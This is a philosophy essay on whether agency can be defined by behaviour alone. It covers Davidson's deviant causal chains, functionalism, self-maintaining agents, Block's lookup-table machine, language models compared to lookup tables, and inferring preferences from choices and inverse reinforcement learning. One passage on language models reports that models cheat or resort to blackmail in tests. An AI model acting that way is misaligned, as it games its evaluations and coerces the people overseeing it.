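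Some philosophers have tried to explain actions by reasons without treating reasons as causes. Carl Ginet holds that the intention accompanying a free action determines which reason the agent is acting on. George Wilson and Scott Sehon appeal to the action's purpose, and treat purpose as basic. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that Davidson has to suppose that some reasons motivate more strongly than others, and that his opponents can suppose the same. Capraru accepts that the opponents have met Davidson's challenge but sets them another, which is to explain why people so often do what they have reason to do. If reasons don't cause actions, this seems an enormous coincidence. This is a good argument for causes, but it has little bearing on externalism. Ginet's view, for instance, rejects the causal claim but still relies on a mental state, the intention.

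### The climber's slip

Davidson saw that causation by a reason was not enough for intentional action. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, yet he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

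Causal chains can also go wrong outside the agent's body. In Davidson's example, taken from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that an intended result must come about roughly as the agent reasoned it would, in this case by a bullet. This condition rules out the pig case but not the climber case, because the climber's reasoning had only one step, from loosening his hold to losing the weight, and events followed it exactly.

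The climber's case goes wrong between his desire and his movement. It doesn't help to require that his belief and desire first make him want to loosen his hold, because that new desire could unnerve him just as the old one did. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause actions. He still thought there was a right way, and that being free to act is a causal power, but he gave up hope of defining that power without relying on the idea of intention.

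Internalists therefore can't define action just as the right movement caused by the right mental states. They also need to specify how those states cause the movement, and it is an open question whether this further condition is internal. Suppose the rope had caught on the climber's glove. If he had meant to drop his companion, he would have shaken it free, whereas the panicking climber would more likely have grabbed it again. Rosenblueth and colleagues used this kind of correction to identify purpose, and an observer could in principle test for it. But the test is harder to apply to an act too quick to correct, and one could imagine a very unusual panic that happened to produce all the right corrections.

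### Mental states as causal roles

Davidson's theory relies on beliefs and desires but doesn't settle what they are. Functionalists say that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role in a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified account of pain as an example. Pain is the state that

- bodily injury tends to cause,
- tends to make a creature anxious, to make it think that its body is damaged and to make it want relief, and
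- causes wincing or moaning if no stronger desire gets in the way.

In people, some kind of nerve activity may play the role of pain, while in a Martian a state of silicon might play it. If both states play that role, both creatures are in pain.

Functionalists, like behaviourists, count a mental state's links to stimuli and behaviour as part of what it is, whatever the creature is made of. They add the state's links to other mental states. A behaviourist might define Blanca's wanting coffee as a disposition to order it when someone offers. A functionalist says that she is disposed to order it if she has no stronger desire to avoid it, so she can want coffee for years without ordering any because she wants even more to sleep at night. Functionalists can explain Putnam's super-spartans in the same way. The super-spartans' pain makes them want relief and believe that they are hurt, but a stronger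 desire stops them from wincing.

In the 1960s Putnam himself compared minds to a machine that follows a table of instructions. Each instruction states what the machine will output, and which state it will enter next, if it receives a certain input in a certain state. A turnstile that costs two coins needs only two instructions:

- in state A, a coin puts it in state B, and the gate stays locked
- in state B, a coin puts it in state A, and the gate opens once

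State B could be a raised lever or an electric charge, as long as a first coin leads to it and it makes the next coin open the gate. Putnam allowed for chance by letting the table give probabilities. But a machine is in only one such state at a time, whereas a person has many beliefs and desires at once. Most functionalists therefore now define mental states through Ramsey sentences, like the one that introduced Ann's states *x* and *y*.

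A second turnstile could have four states, A, B, C and D. Each coin moves it to the next state, and from D back to A, and the gate opens on every second coin. No sequence of coins can distinguish it from the first turnstile, but the two have different tables. If mental states are states of this kind, two systems with the same policy could have different mental states.

The best externalist reply is that we identify functional roles through behaviour. A Ramsey sentence mentions only stimuli, behaviour and some unnamed states that connect them. For a machine with finitely many states, the externalist can be more precise by merging any two states from which the machine would respond in the same way to every future series of inputs. In the second turnstile, A merges with C, and B with D, which gives the table of the first. Merging always gives the smallest table that produces the behaviour, which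 is unique apart from the names of the states. The policy alone therefore determines one set of states, and an externalist can say that these are the only ones that matter.

A functionalist can answer that the smallest table only summarises the behaviour, whereas the theory is about the states that produce it. The table also doesn't divide each total state into separate beliefs and desires, which is what we wanted to know about Ann. This answer comes most naturally to functionalists who take the roles from scientific psychology rather than common sense, since experiments might show that a person has the extra states. But it needs a case in which such a difference in internal states matters to agency, such as Block's machine that converses by looking up its answers. Theorems that derive a world model from competent behaviour would not provide such a case, because a definition needn't require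 a structure that the behaviour already guarantees.

### Agents that maintain themselves

A third kind of internalism defines agency without appealing to beliefs and desires. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde object that most definitions from robotics and artificial intelligence rely on words such as "goal" and "action", which themselves need explaining. They propose three conditions for agency.

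The first is individuality, which means that an agent has to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, lamp and computer form one workplace only because of an office worker's interest in them, whereas a living cell distinguishes itself by continually producing its own parts, including its membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent's boundary depended on an observer, the observer's boundary would depend on another observer, and so on without end. This regress is a problem only for someone who thinks that every boundary depends on an observer. An externalist could reply that some nonliving things have boundaries of their own.

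The second condition is an asymmetry between the agent and its surroundings. It can't be that the agent supplies the energy, because a gliding bird supplies hardly any. Nor can it be that the agent has more influence over its own motion. A diver and someone who falls off a cliff move in nearly the same way on the way down, and gravity dominates both movements. The difference is that the diver brought the fall about by jumping. If *S* is the state of the agent, *E* the state of its environment and *Q* the conditions under which they affect each other, then

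d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*) and d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*).

So far the two sides are on a par. But for some period the agent also changes one or more of the conditions, *p*, by an amount that depends on its own state:

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*).

The environment typically doesn't do this. In the diver's case, *p* includes whether there is solid ground under her feet.

The third condition is that the agent acts according to norms of its own. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity, a cell can fail to keep itself alive. Some outcomes are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, whatever anyone else wants from it. Barandiaran and colleagues test several cases against the three conditions.

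| | Individual | Modulates the interaction | Meets its own norms | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each verdict applies to one interaction, so the person with the tremor is still an agent when she reaches for a cup. The bacterium passes because it changes how often its flagella, the filaments that propel it, reverse their rotation, so it tends to move toward higher concentrations of food. The food keeps its chemistry running, and that chemistry rebuilds the bacterium, including its flagella.

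A thermostat would not qualify as an agent. Its metal strip and magnet don't keep each other in existence, and both would last for years unused. The thermostat arguably modulates its interaction with the room when it switches the furnace, but the householder chooses the temperature, and if the room freezes, nothing has gone wrong for the thermostat. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) draws the same contrast between a thermostat, which gets its function from people, and an organism, whose parts have functions because they help to maintain the organism that keeps them working.

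Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that we have to look inside a system to tell whether it meets the conditions. An externalist can object that they have stipulated this, and that their definition excludes clear agents. A driverless taxi takes its destination from the passenger, but it chooses the route and avoids accidents by itself. It fails the third condition because whether it arrives makes no difference to its own survival. Chai and Railton, who discuss driverless vehicles at length, see little reason to deny even a robot vacuum cleaner "some title to being an agent". To exclude the taxi, Barandiaran and colleagues have to show that agency requires self-maintenance, not just that living things maintain themselves, and they rely for this mainly on how people ordinarily talk about action.

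People also act against their own survival, as hunger strikers do. Barandiaran and colleagues can allow for this because their definition doesn't require metabolism, which is only their clearest example. The self-maintaining network could consist of habits, patterns of brain activity or social customs, and an artificial system could in principle have one. A hunger striker might be maintaining a political identity at the expense of her body. But the more kinds of network they allow, the less clear it is what the definition excludes. They also admit that the modeller often has to choose what counts as changing a condition of the interaction and what counts as ordinary influence, which is awkward for a definition meant to work without an observer.

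Other internalists disagree about whether the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues is too strict or too loose. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, think it assumes too much about perception, action and norms. They require only that a system organise information about its surroundings into a model that it uses in later interactions. López-Díaz and Gershenson group the definition with accounts they consider too permissive, since a flame or a hurricane can also be stable. They require an agent to anticipate possible futures as well. Their criticism seems unfair, because the definition already requires a system to regulate its interactions according to its own norms.

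Simon McGregor objected in 2016 that the definition was hard to state mathematically, and used Dennett's intentional stance instead. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) replies that predicting behaviour is different from finding the mechanism that starts an action. This is right, but an externalist can be just as interested in mechanisms and still define agents by what they do.

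### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that it is circular to infer agency from behaviour alone. If we look only at behaviour, it becomes the mark of agency by default, and we can't tell a real agent from a good imitation. They give the example of the best poker player at a table, who may lose through bad luck but would have won with other cards.

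The externalist's argument isn't really circular. Externalists say openly that agency consists in behaviour or dispositions, and Kagan and colleagues' complaint assumes that it consists in something else. The poker example doesn't support their complaint either, because what the player would have done with other cards is a disposition. Kagan and colleagues also cite research on artificial agents that try to keep as many options open as possible. These agents can do as well as agents that maximise reward, but their behaviour varies much more, so an observer could tell the two kinds apart.

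They propose dividing systems into three classes by how an input *I* becomes an output *R*, where *ε* is random error.

- A Class I system has no memory and only scales its input: *R*(*t*) = *α*(*t*) *I*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*). The scale *α* may vary, but not because of the input. Examples include an ordinary resistor and a simple reflex.
- A Class II system transforms its input by a fixed rule *T*, and its response can depend on past inputs: *R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + *ε*(*t*). The main example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received before.
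- In a Class III system, past outputs change the rule itself: *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + *ε*ₜ, and *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ). Examples include networks of living neurons and a memristor with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity.

According to Kagan and colleagues, only Class III systems can be agents, but not all of them are. The adjustable memristor, for instance, belongs to Class III but isn't obviously an agent.

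They simulated a thermostat and the two memristors and plotted each device's output against a regularly alternating input. The thermostat's points fell on two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, which showed that it had memory. The adjustable memristor's loop drifted, which showed that its response was changing. These are measurements of inputs and outputs, so an externalist could use them too.

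The thermostat fits the scheme badly. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same kind of device, in Class II. McCarthy's thermostat belongs in Class II because its output sometimes depends on its past. The simulated thermostat follows a fixed timetable regardless of its input, so it is more like a timer. Under the scheme, a household thermostat is still not an agent, since neither class qualifies.

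The boundary between Class II and Class III matters more, and it is hard to draw. The current through the ordinary memristor is *i* = *V*/ℛ(*η*), where *V* is the voltage, ℛ the resistance and *η* an internal state that records the past. In the simulation *η* changes at the rate

d*η*/d*t* = *c i* − *a η*,

where *c* and *a* are constants. At any moment the device's rule is "divide the voltage by the present resistance", and its past output *i* has helped to determine that resistance. This is the form that defines Class III, although Kagan and colleagues put the device in Class II. They reply that the law governing *η* never changes. But the laws that govern the adjustable memristor's sensitivity never change either.

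One can describe any Class III system as having a fixed rule by counting the changing rule as part of a larger internal state. Kagan and colleagues could insist that the difference lies in how a device is built, for example in whether it stores a change in its settings or in its memory of recent inputs. They would then have to explain why the storage location should affect whether a device can be an agent when its output is the same either way.

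## Can two systems behave alike and differ in agency?

A function pairs each input with an output, and an algorithm is a step-by-step method for computing a function. For example, *x* + *x* and 2*x* are two algorithms for the same function.

Sorting gives a more striking example. One way to put a thousand numbers in order is to look through them all for the smallest, set it aside, and repeat with the rest. This takes 499,500 comparisons. Merge sort splits the list in half repeatedly until each piece holds one number, then merges the pieces in order, and it never needs more than 8,977 comparisons. Both methods return the same list. Someone with a stopwatch could tell which one a computer was using, and an externalist can count its speed as part of its behaviour. But a programmer could make the faster method wait before answering, and then an outside observer couldn't tell the two apart.

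### Machines that no experiment can tell apart

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. His machines have a finite number of states, and each state shows a particular output. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives a smaller example than the two turnstiles that no sequence of coins can distinguish. One machine has two states that both show 0, and the only input leaves its state unchanged. The other has a single state, which also shows 0. Whatever the experimenter does, both machines produce a row of 0s.

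Moore also found that an experimenter may be unable to identify a machine's state even when its states respond differently.

| State | Lamp | Button 0 leads to | Button 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

Suppose the lamp is off. If the experimenter presses 0, the lamp lights if the machine was in A or C and stays off if it was in B. But A and C both lead to D, so no later press can show which of the two it was in. Pressing 1 first would identify C, but A and B would both lead to C, so no later press could tell them apart. With only one copy of the machine, the experimenter can't be sure of finding the original state.

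This is only a limit on evidence, because A, B and C have different dispositions. States *p* and *q*, by contrast, have exactly the same dispositions. If two systems with the same dispositions could differ in agency, agency would not depend on dispositions alone. But nobody would call either of Calude and colleagues' machines an agent, so a counterexample needs more lifelike systems.

### Block's machine

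The best-known candidate for a pair of systems that behave alike but differ in agency comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who presented it as an objection to the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) starts by improving the Turing test as a definition of intelligence, meaning the possession of any thought or reason at all. Human judges may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or be fooled by an unintelligent one. Joseph Weizenbaum's two-hundred-line program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words like "father" and returning stock replies, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore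 removes the judge and requires only a capacity to reply sensibly, since an intelligent person may be paralysed or have a reason to hide their intelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that behaviourists can say what makes a reply sensible without using mental terms.

This definition avoids the standard objections to behaviourism. Putnam's super-spartans hide their pain, and a good actor could fake pain, but it is hard to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly without having it. Block's argument against the definition is as follows:

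1. Suppose that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.
2. A machine could have this capacity merely by looking up stored conversations.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not that capacity, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Programmers build the machine by listing every conversation people could type in an hour in which one party always makes sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth from one of them, and so on. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

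Block claims only that some kinds of processing are too simple to count as intelligent, not that every intelligent being must work as we do. If Martians wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds processed sentences differently.

### From intelligence to agency

An argument about agency needs more than a machine that types, and Block extends his example to a robot. He argues that an intelligent being could have senses that register only finitely many differences. Suppose Martian eyes send the brain pictures made of *n* dots, each black or white. There are 2ⁿ possible pictures and 2ⁿᵏ possible sequences of *k* pictures, so programmers could in principle list a movement for every sequence.

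The robot must also match a particular agent, since two systems can both behave sensibly without behaving alike. Block admits he hasn't shown that his machine could duplicate a real person's responses, but he thinks the programmers could use a theory of Aunt Bertha's psychology to work out what she would do. Suppose they do this for every situation she could meet, and build a robot that looks like her.

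The robot would then pass the external tests for agency. If a plumber connected Bertha's taps the wrong way round, she would scald a finger once and then use the other tap. The robot would do the same, because its table has an entry for that history too. It would adapt when its actions had different effects, as Kenton and colleagues require, and we could predict its behavior from Dennett's intentional stance as well as we could predict Bertha's.

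Finally, the argument needs the premise that the robot isn't an agent, which doesn't follow from its lack of intelligence. Barandiaran and colleagues count bacteria as agents without claiming that they think. An internalist could say that the kind of agency Bertha has requires thought, or could judge directly that the robot isn't acting. Bertha turns the tap because she wants warm water, whereas the robot turns it because the entry for its history specifies that movement. But externalists who explain a person's reasons by her dispositions will say that the robot turns the tap for the same reason as Bertha, since it has all her dispositions.

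The internalist can point to a real difference between Bertha and the robot. If a surgeon could remove Bertha's belief that the left-hand tap is hot, many of her dispositions would change together, including how she runs a bath and what she advises a guest. The robot has no single item corresponding to that belief. Changing one entry leaves the others as they were, so someone would have to change every entry that involves the tap. This difference is a better reason to deny that the robot is an agent than a comparison with a toaster, but the internalist still has to show that agency requires states that each guide many actions.

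### Whether the table could exist

Block's table would be absurdly large. If each of 100 positions can hold any of 10,000 words, the number of possible strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

A hundred words take less than a minute to say. Most hundred-word strings are nonsense, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, there would be 10³⁰⁰ sensible ones, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

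In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) estimates how large a table would have to be for an hour-long test. He limits each of the judge's messages to 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, which leaves about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages. Fifty exchanges therefore require more than 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. The table must also store pauses, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if she didn't.

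Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because behaviourists were offering an account of what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute such an account. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot disagree. They say Turing meant only that any machine that passes the test in the actual world thinks, so a machine that could not exist in the actual world is not a counterexample.

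The same distinction applies to agency. If external grounding is a thesis about what agency consists in, the lookup table remains an objection however large it would have to be. If it is a thesis about how to detect agents, the table isn't a problem, because anyone who meets a fluent stranger can be certain that the stranger isn't consulting 10^17,500 entries. Whether competent behaviour also rules out other unstructured systems is a separate question.

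According to Block, Dennett accepted the definition of intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies, but tried to exclude the machine by requiring that the system avoid searches that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block rightly answers that this is a condition on internal processing, and that Dennett concedes the point by adding it. An externalist would do better to keep the original definition, accept that the machine would be intelligent, and add that no such machine could exist.

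Block also imagines a computer that avoids the exponential search by calculating the path of every particle in your body and moving a robot exactly as you would move. He thinks this computer is arguably unintelligent too, though he admits his case is incomplete. This is much less obvious than it is for the table. The simulation has a counterpart for every state of your brain, so altering the part that corresponds to one of your beliefs would change many of the robot's dispositions together, just as changing that belief would change many of yours.

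### Whether the fault is in the behaviour

Some philosophers agree that the typing machine is unintelligent but deny that its inner workings are the reason. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that it is unintelligent because its linguistic behaviour is deficient, and that the example even supports a version of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

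One could develop this reply by noting that what people say depends on their surroundings. If you ask Bertha whether the rain has stopped, she will look out of the window. The typing machine can only give an answer its programmers wrote beforehand. Block says his machine could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years, but even Crusoe could tell you about the weather on his island. This is a good objection to treating typed conversation as a sufficient test, but it doesn't apply to the robot, which has an entry for every view from the window.

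Another behavioural difference is that Bertha can keep talking when the hour is up, but the machine has no replies left in its table, so their policies differ. Block replies that people die, and that programmers could make the table long enough to outlast anyone. A critic might insist that Bertha would go on replying sensibly if she lived for a thousand years. Block answers that her memory might fill up first, so the critic would have to imagine her with unlimited memory and other improvements to her mind. That requires describing her internal structure, which behaviourists try to avoid.

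### Who did the thinking

Another reply, which Block himself gives, is that the table's conversation does show intelligence, but it is the intelligence of the people who compiled the table. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that the person copying them is good at chess.

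McDermott presses the point further than Block wanted by imagining an actor who answers the judge live, pretending to be Bertha. He then replaces the actor with a crowd of 10³⁶⁷ tiny actors, each of whom records a reply to one possible next message, and the judge hears the recording that fits the message actually sent. Next, the crowd works two messages ahead, then three, until it has recorded replies for the whole hour. At each stage the judge is still hearing from the actors after a delay. McDermott concludes that a table compiled by people shouldn't be allowed to take the test, because it only relays what they thought.

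An externalist could use this to explain why the robot seems not to be an agent. Its behaviour comes from other agents, and an observer could have watched them compile the table. But this explanation makes agency depend on history as well as dispositions, and it fails if the table came about by chance. Block says in a footnote that a machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. So his reason for calling the machine unintelligent is not that its puns came from the compilers.

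McDermott describes another way to make the table, with no actors. Suppose that a program really does model Bertha's mind. Let *K*₀ be what it knows at the start, *u*(*K*, *x*) what it knows after a message *x*, and *r*(*K*, *x*) its reply. Its replies to the first two messages are

*r*(*K*₀, *x*₁) and *r*(*u*(*K*₀, *x*₁), *x*₂).

The program normally runs in a loop, reading a message, replying and updating what it knows. Only finitely many series of messages can fit in an hour, so a compiler (a program that rewrites other programs) can replace the loop with a table that has a separate instruction for each series. With two possible messages per turn and three turns, the table would have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 instructions. Compilers routinely make smaller changes of this kind to speed programs up. Each change preserves what the program does, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program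 would stop being intelligent. He argues that the table therefore has mental states if the original program does.

McDermott hasn't shown that a bare table thinks. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show this, any more than it shows that a man who loses his hairs one at a time never goes bald. The final step is also a problem, because to turn *r*(*u*(*K*₀, *x*₁), *x*₂) into a fixed reply, the compiler has to run the program on that conversation. If running the program amounts to thinking, the thinking happened while the compiler was making the table, much as it did with the actors. If the compiler leaves the formulas in place, the finished machine still works out its replies instead of just looking them up.

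He is more convincing when he argues that a diagram of every possible conversation doesn't show how a machine gets from one point in it to the next. A label that identifies any one of 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ points needs only about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes. A machine could store its place in the conversation as such a label and use a detailed model of Bertha to work out its replies. The diagram describes the machine's policy but doesn't specify its internal structure. Block's argument therefore depends on the machine actually looking up its replies.

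### Language models as lookup tables

People have often compared language models to lookup tables. *Against LLM reductionism* (2023) objects to calling them "just" massive lookup tables, citing evidence that they can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world similar to ours. Size also counts against a literal comparison with Block's machine, because a model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, has far too few to store 10³⁰⁰ conversations separately.

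*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) uses the phrase for a different claim, that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. The claim implies that models should do worse than people at rare tasks, such as chess with altered rules. Block's machine would not have this weakness, because its programmers covered every case. The theory therefore predicts a difference in behaviour that observers can test. A model that solved a problem no one had solved before would count against the theory, unless "sufficiently similar" is so loose that almost anything qualifies.

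*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) tries to explain what its author sees as "capable behavior without apparent agent structure". In 2019, the author would have predicted that systems as capable as those of early 2026 would pursue their goals ruthlessly. The paper proposes that a model contains a huge number of circuits, small computations that each take only a few sequential steps. The circuits share the same parameters, and one circuit's output can be another's input. A quick parallel process selects the circuits that suit the problem, which makes the model resemble a lookup table.

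The evidence for this is informal. The author observes that models facing a hard problem often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to form a new plan. When models cheat or resort to blackmail in tests, they seem to be seizing an opportunity rather than following a larger scheme. The author admits that long written reasoning complicates this account, because it lets a model carry out many more steps in sequence.

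Several commenters on the post accept much of this description but reject the conclusions. The author thinks that a model's written reasoning is a narrow channel, since each word or word fragment carries only about ten bits from one step to the next. David Mannheim replies that people also have limited short-term memory and mostly rely on shallow heuristics, but still get things done. Another commenter points out that a model can also draw on its internal states from earlier in the text, which hold far more than ten bits. A third objects that shallow circuits can be combined into almost any program, as simple logic gates are in a computer. This objection is the most serious, because it means simple parts don't prevent a system from planning.

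Even if the post is right, a language model differs from Block's machine because its circuits compute their outputs. The same circuit may contribute to many replies, so changing one could alter many dispositions together. The post's evidence also comes mainly from what models do. If they drop a plan after one failure and rarely build on what went wrong, their dispositions differ from those of a persistent planner, and an externalist can therefore call them weaker agents. The shallow circuits would support internalism only if they produced the same dispositions as a system that plans ahead and there were some further reason to deny that the model was an agent.

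## Does behaviour settle what an agent wants and believes?

Block's robot has all of Aunt Bertha's dispositions, so an externalist has to say it has all her beliefs and desires. But her dispositions may fit more than one set of beliefs and desires. If they do, the externalist must either find something external that picks out one set or accept that no fact settles which set is hers. An internalist can say that facts inside her head settle it. Economists have long inferred people's desires from their choices, and computer scientists have since proved exact results about how much such inferences can show.

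### Preferences revealed by choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to describe consumers without relying on psychology. His main assumption, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, was that a person who chooses *x* when *y* is available never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Suppose two people each choose from four menus.

| Menu | Clara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | tea | tea |
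| Coffee or juice | coffee | coffee |
| Tea or juice | tea | juice |
| Tea, coffee or juice | tea | coffee |

Clara meets the condition, and ranking tea above coffee and coffee above juice explains all her choices. Dev fails it because he took tea when he could have had coffee, and coffee when he could have had tea. His choices from the pairs form a cycle, so he would have failed whatever he took from the full menu. In general, someone who makes one choice from every possible menu meets the condition if and only if some ranking explains all their choices, and that ranking is unique.

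Clara's choices may not give external grounding what it needs, because they identify a unique ranking only if she picks what she ranks highest. If she always picked what she ranked lowest, the same choices would reveal the opposite ranking. Economists assume that she doesn't do this, because none of her choices could rule it out.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend an economics without psychology in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. On their view, to say that Clara prefers tea is only to describe what she chooses, so a brain scan couldn't refute it. *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) points out that they don't object to economists borrowing ideas from psychology for their models. A critic writing for Econlib (2006) agrees that findings in one subject can't refute claims in an unrelated one, but complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics a separate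 subject by definition. Their definition may suit economists who want to predict demand, but it doesn't show that wanting is just choosing. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that even standard economics has content that no choice procedure could reveal, and that economists already use evidence other than choices.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that sensible people violate the consistency condition. A dinner guest who sees one apple left in the bowl politely takes nothing, but she would have taken an apple if there had been two. Her choice between an apple and nothing changes when a second apple is added, though she isn't confused about what she wants.

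An economist can restore consistency by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options. But if any change of menu can create new options, no choices could ever violate the condition, because Dev's coffee from the full menu would also be a new option. The economist has to know which differences matter to the chooser, and further behaviour can help show this. If the guest also leaves the last biscuit and the last chair, but finishes the apples when she dines alone, good manners explain her choices well. The economist is then interpreting her conduct as a whole, much as Dennett does, rather than inferring a preference from each choice separately.

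A deeper problem is that choices reveal an agent's desires only to someone who already knows its beliefs, and vice versa. For example, Romeo takes poison when he could have waited a little and left with Juliet. An observer who didn't know he thought she was dead could conclude that he preferred death to a life with her. This circularity troubled analytical behaviourists. The philosopher Daniel Hausman raised it in 2000, and McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) take it up in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*.

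Decision theorists have tried to separate beliefs from preferences by using bets. Suppose Ann, who may or may not take her umbrella, has a choice between £10 if it rains tomorrow and £10 if it stays dry. If she doesn't mind which she gets, she apparently thinks that rain is as likely as not. But £10 may be worth twice as much to her on a wet day, when she needs a taxi. A one-in-three chance of rain would then explain her indifference equally well, because

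1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices among bets, such as bets on the weather, are consistent enough, they determine the probabilities the person assigns. But he had to assume that a prize is worth the same to the person whatever the weather.

Dietrich and List (2012) argue against behaviourism in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. They hold that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, like electrons, not just redescriptions of behaviour. But they also reject the radical view that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes. The comparison with electrons helps show how a preference can explain choices that an agent has yet to make. It works less well against an externalist like Dennett, who also thinks preferences are real but takes them to be patterns in what the agent is disposed to do.

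### Rewards inferred from a policy

Computer scientists call their version of the problem inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function *R* assigns a number to each action in each state of the environment, and the task is to work out *R* from a policy. Researchers have used such methods to understand animals as well as to train machines (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

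A policy alone can't determine the reward. If the reward *R* is zero everywhere, every action earns the same, so every policy is optimal. Even a mouse that runs to the cheese every time is therefore behaving in a way that is consistent with being indifferent to everything.

The second case reverses the sign of the reward. For any state *s*, the action *a* with the highest reward *R*(*s*, *a*) also has the lowest value of −*R*(*s*, *a*). Suppose one mouse earns 1 for going right and 0 for going left. If it maximises its reward, it goes right. A second mouse earns −1 for going right and 0 for going left. If it minimises its reward, it also goes right. The two mice would react identically to any change an experimenter made.

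Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise these cases in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly still has to find a pair (*p*, *R*) for which *p*(*R*) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because there is always some planner that turns it into π.

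One might expect a preference for simple explanations to get rid of the silly pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Start with the pair that we would consider correct, which describes what a person wants and how they tend to go wrong. A short program can apply its planner to its reward and get π. Another short step then turns π into any of three degenerate pairs:

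- a planner that follows π whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

If *K* stands for complexity and *c* for the length of the extra steps, then

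*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(correct pair) + *c*.

The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. A reversed pair, (−*p*, −*R*), also fits, where −*p* treats any reward as *p* would treat its negative. It is about as simple as the correct pair, but it implies that the person wants the opposite of what they actually want.

This argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language with a one-character name for the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann set such languages aside as unreasonable. They also conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and support this with examples of how much detail a planner would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A correct planner would have to specify how strong this effect is, and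 why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares pairs that predict the same behaviour to two physical theories that always give the same predictions, so that a physicist could use either. But it matters which pair is correct, because people act on one another's preferences. A helper who thought that someone wanted −*R* would work hard to make that person miserable. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's wants all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation.

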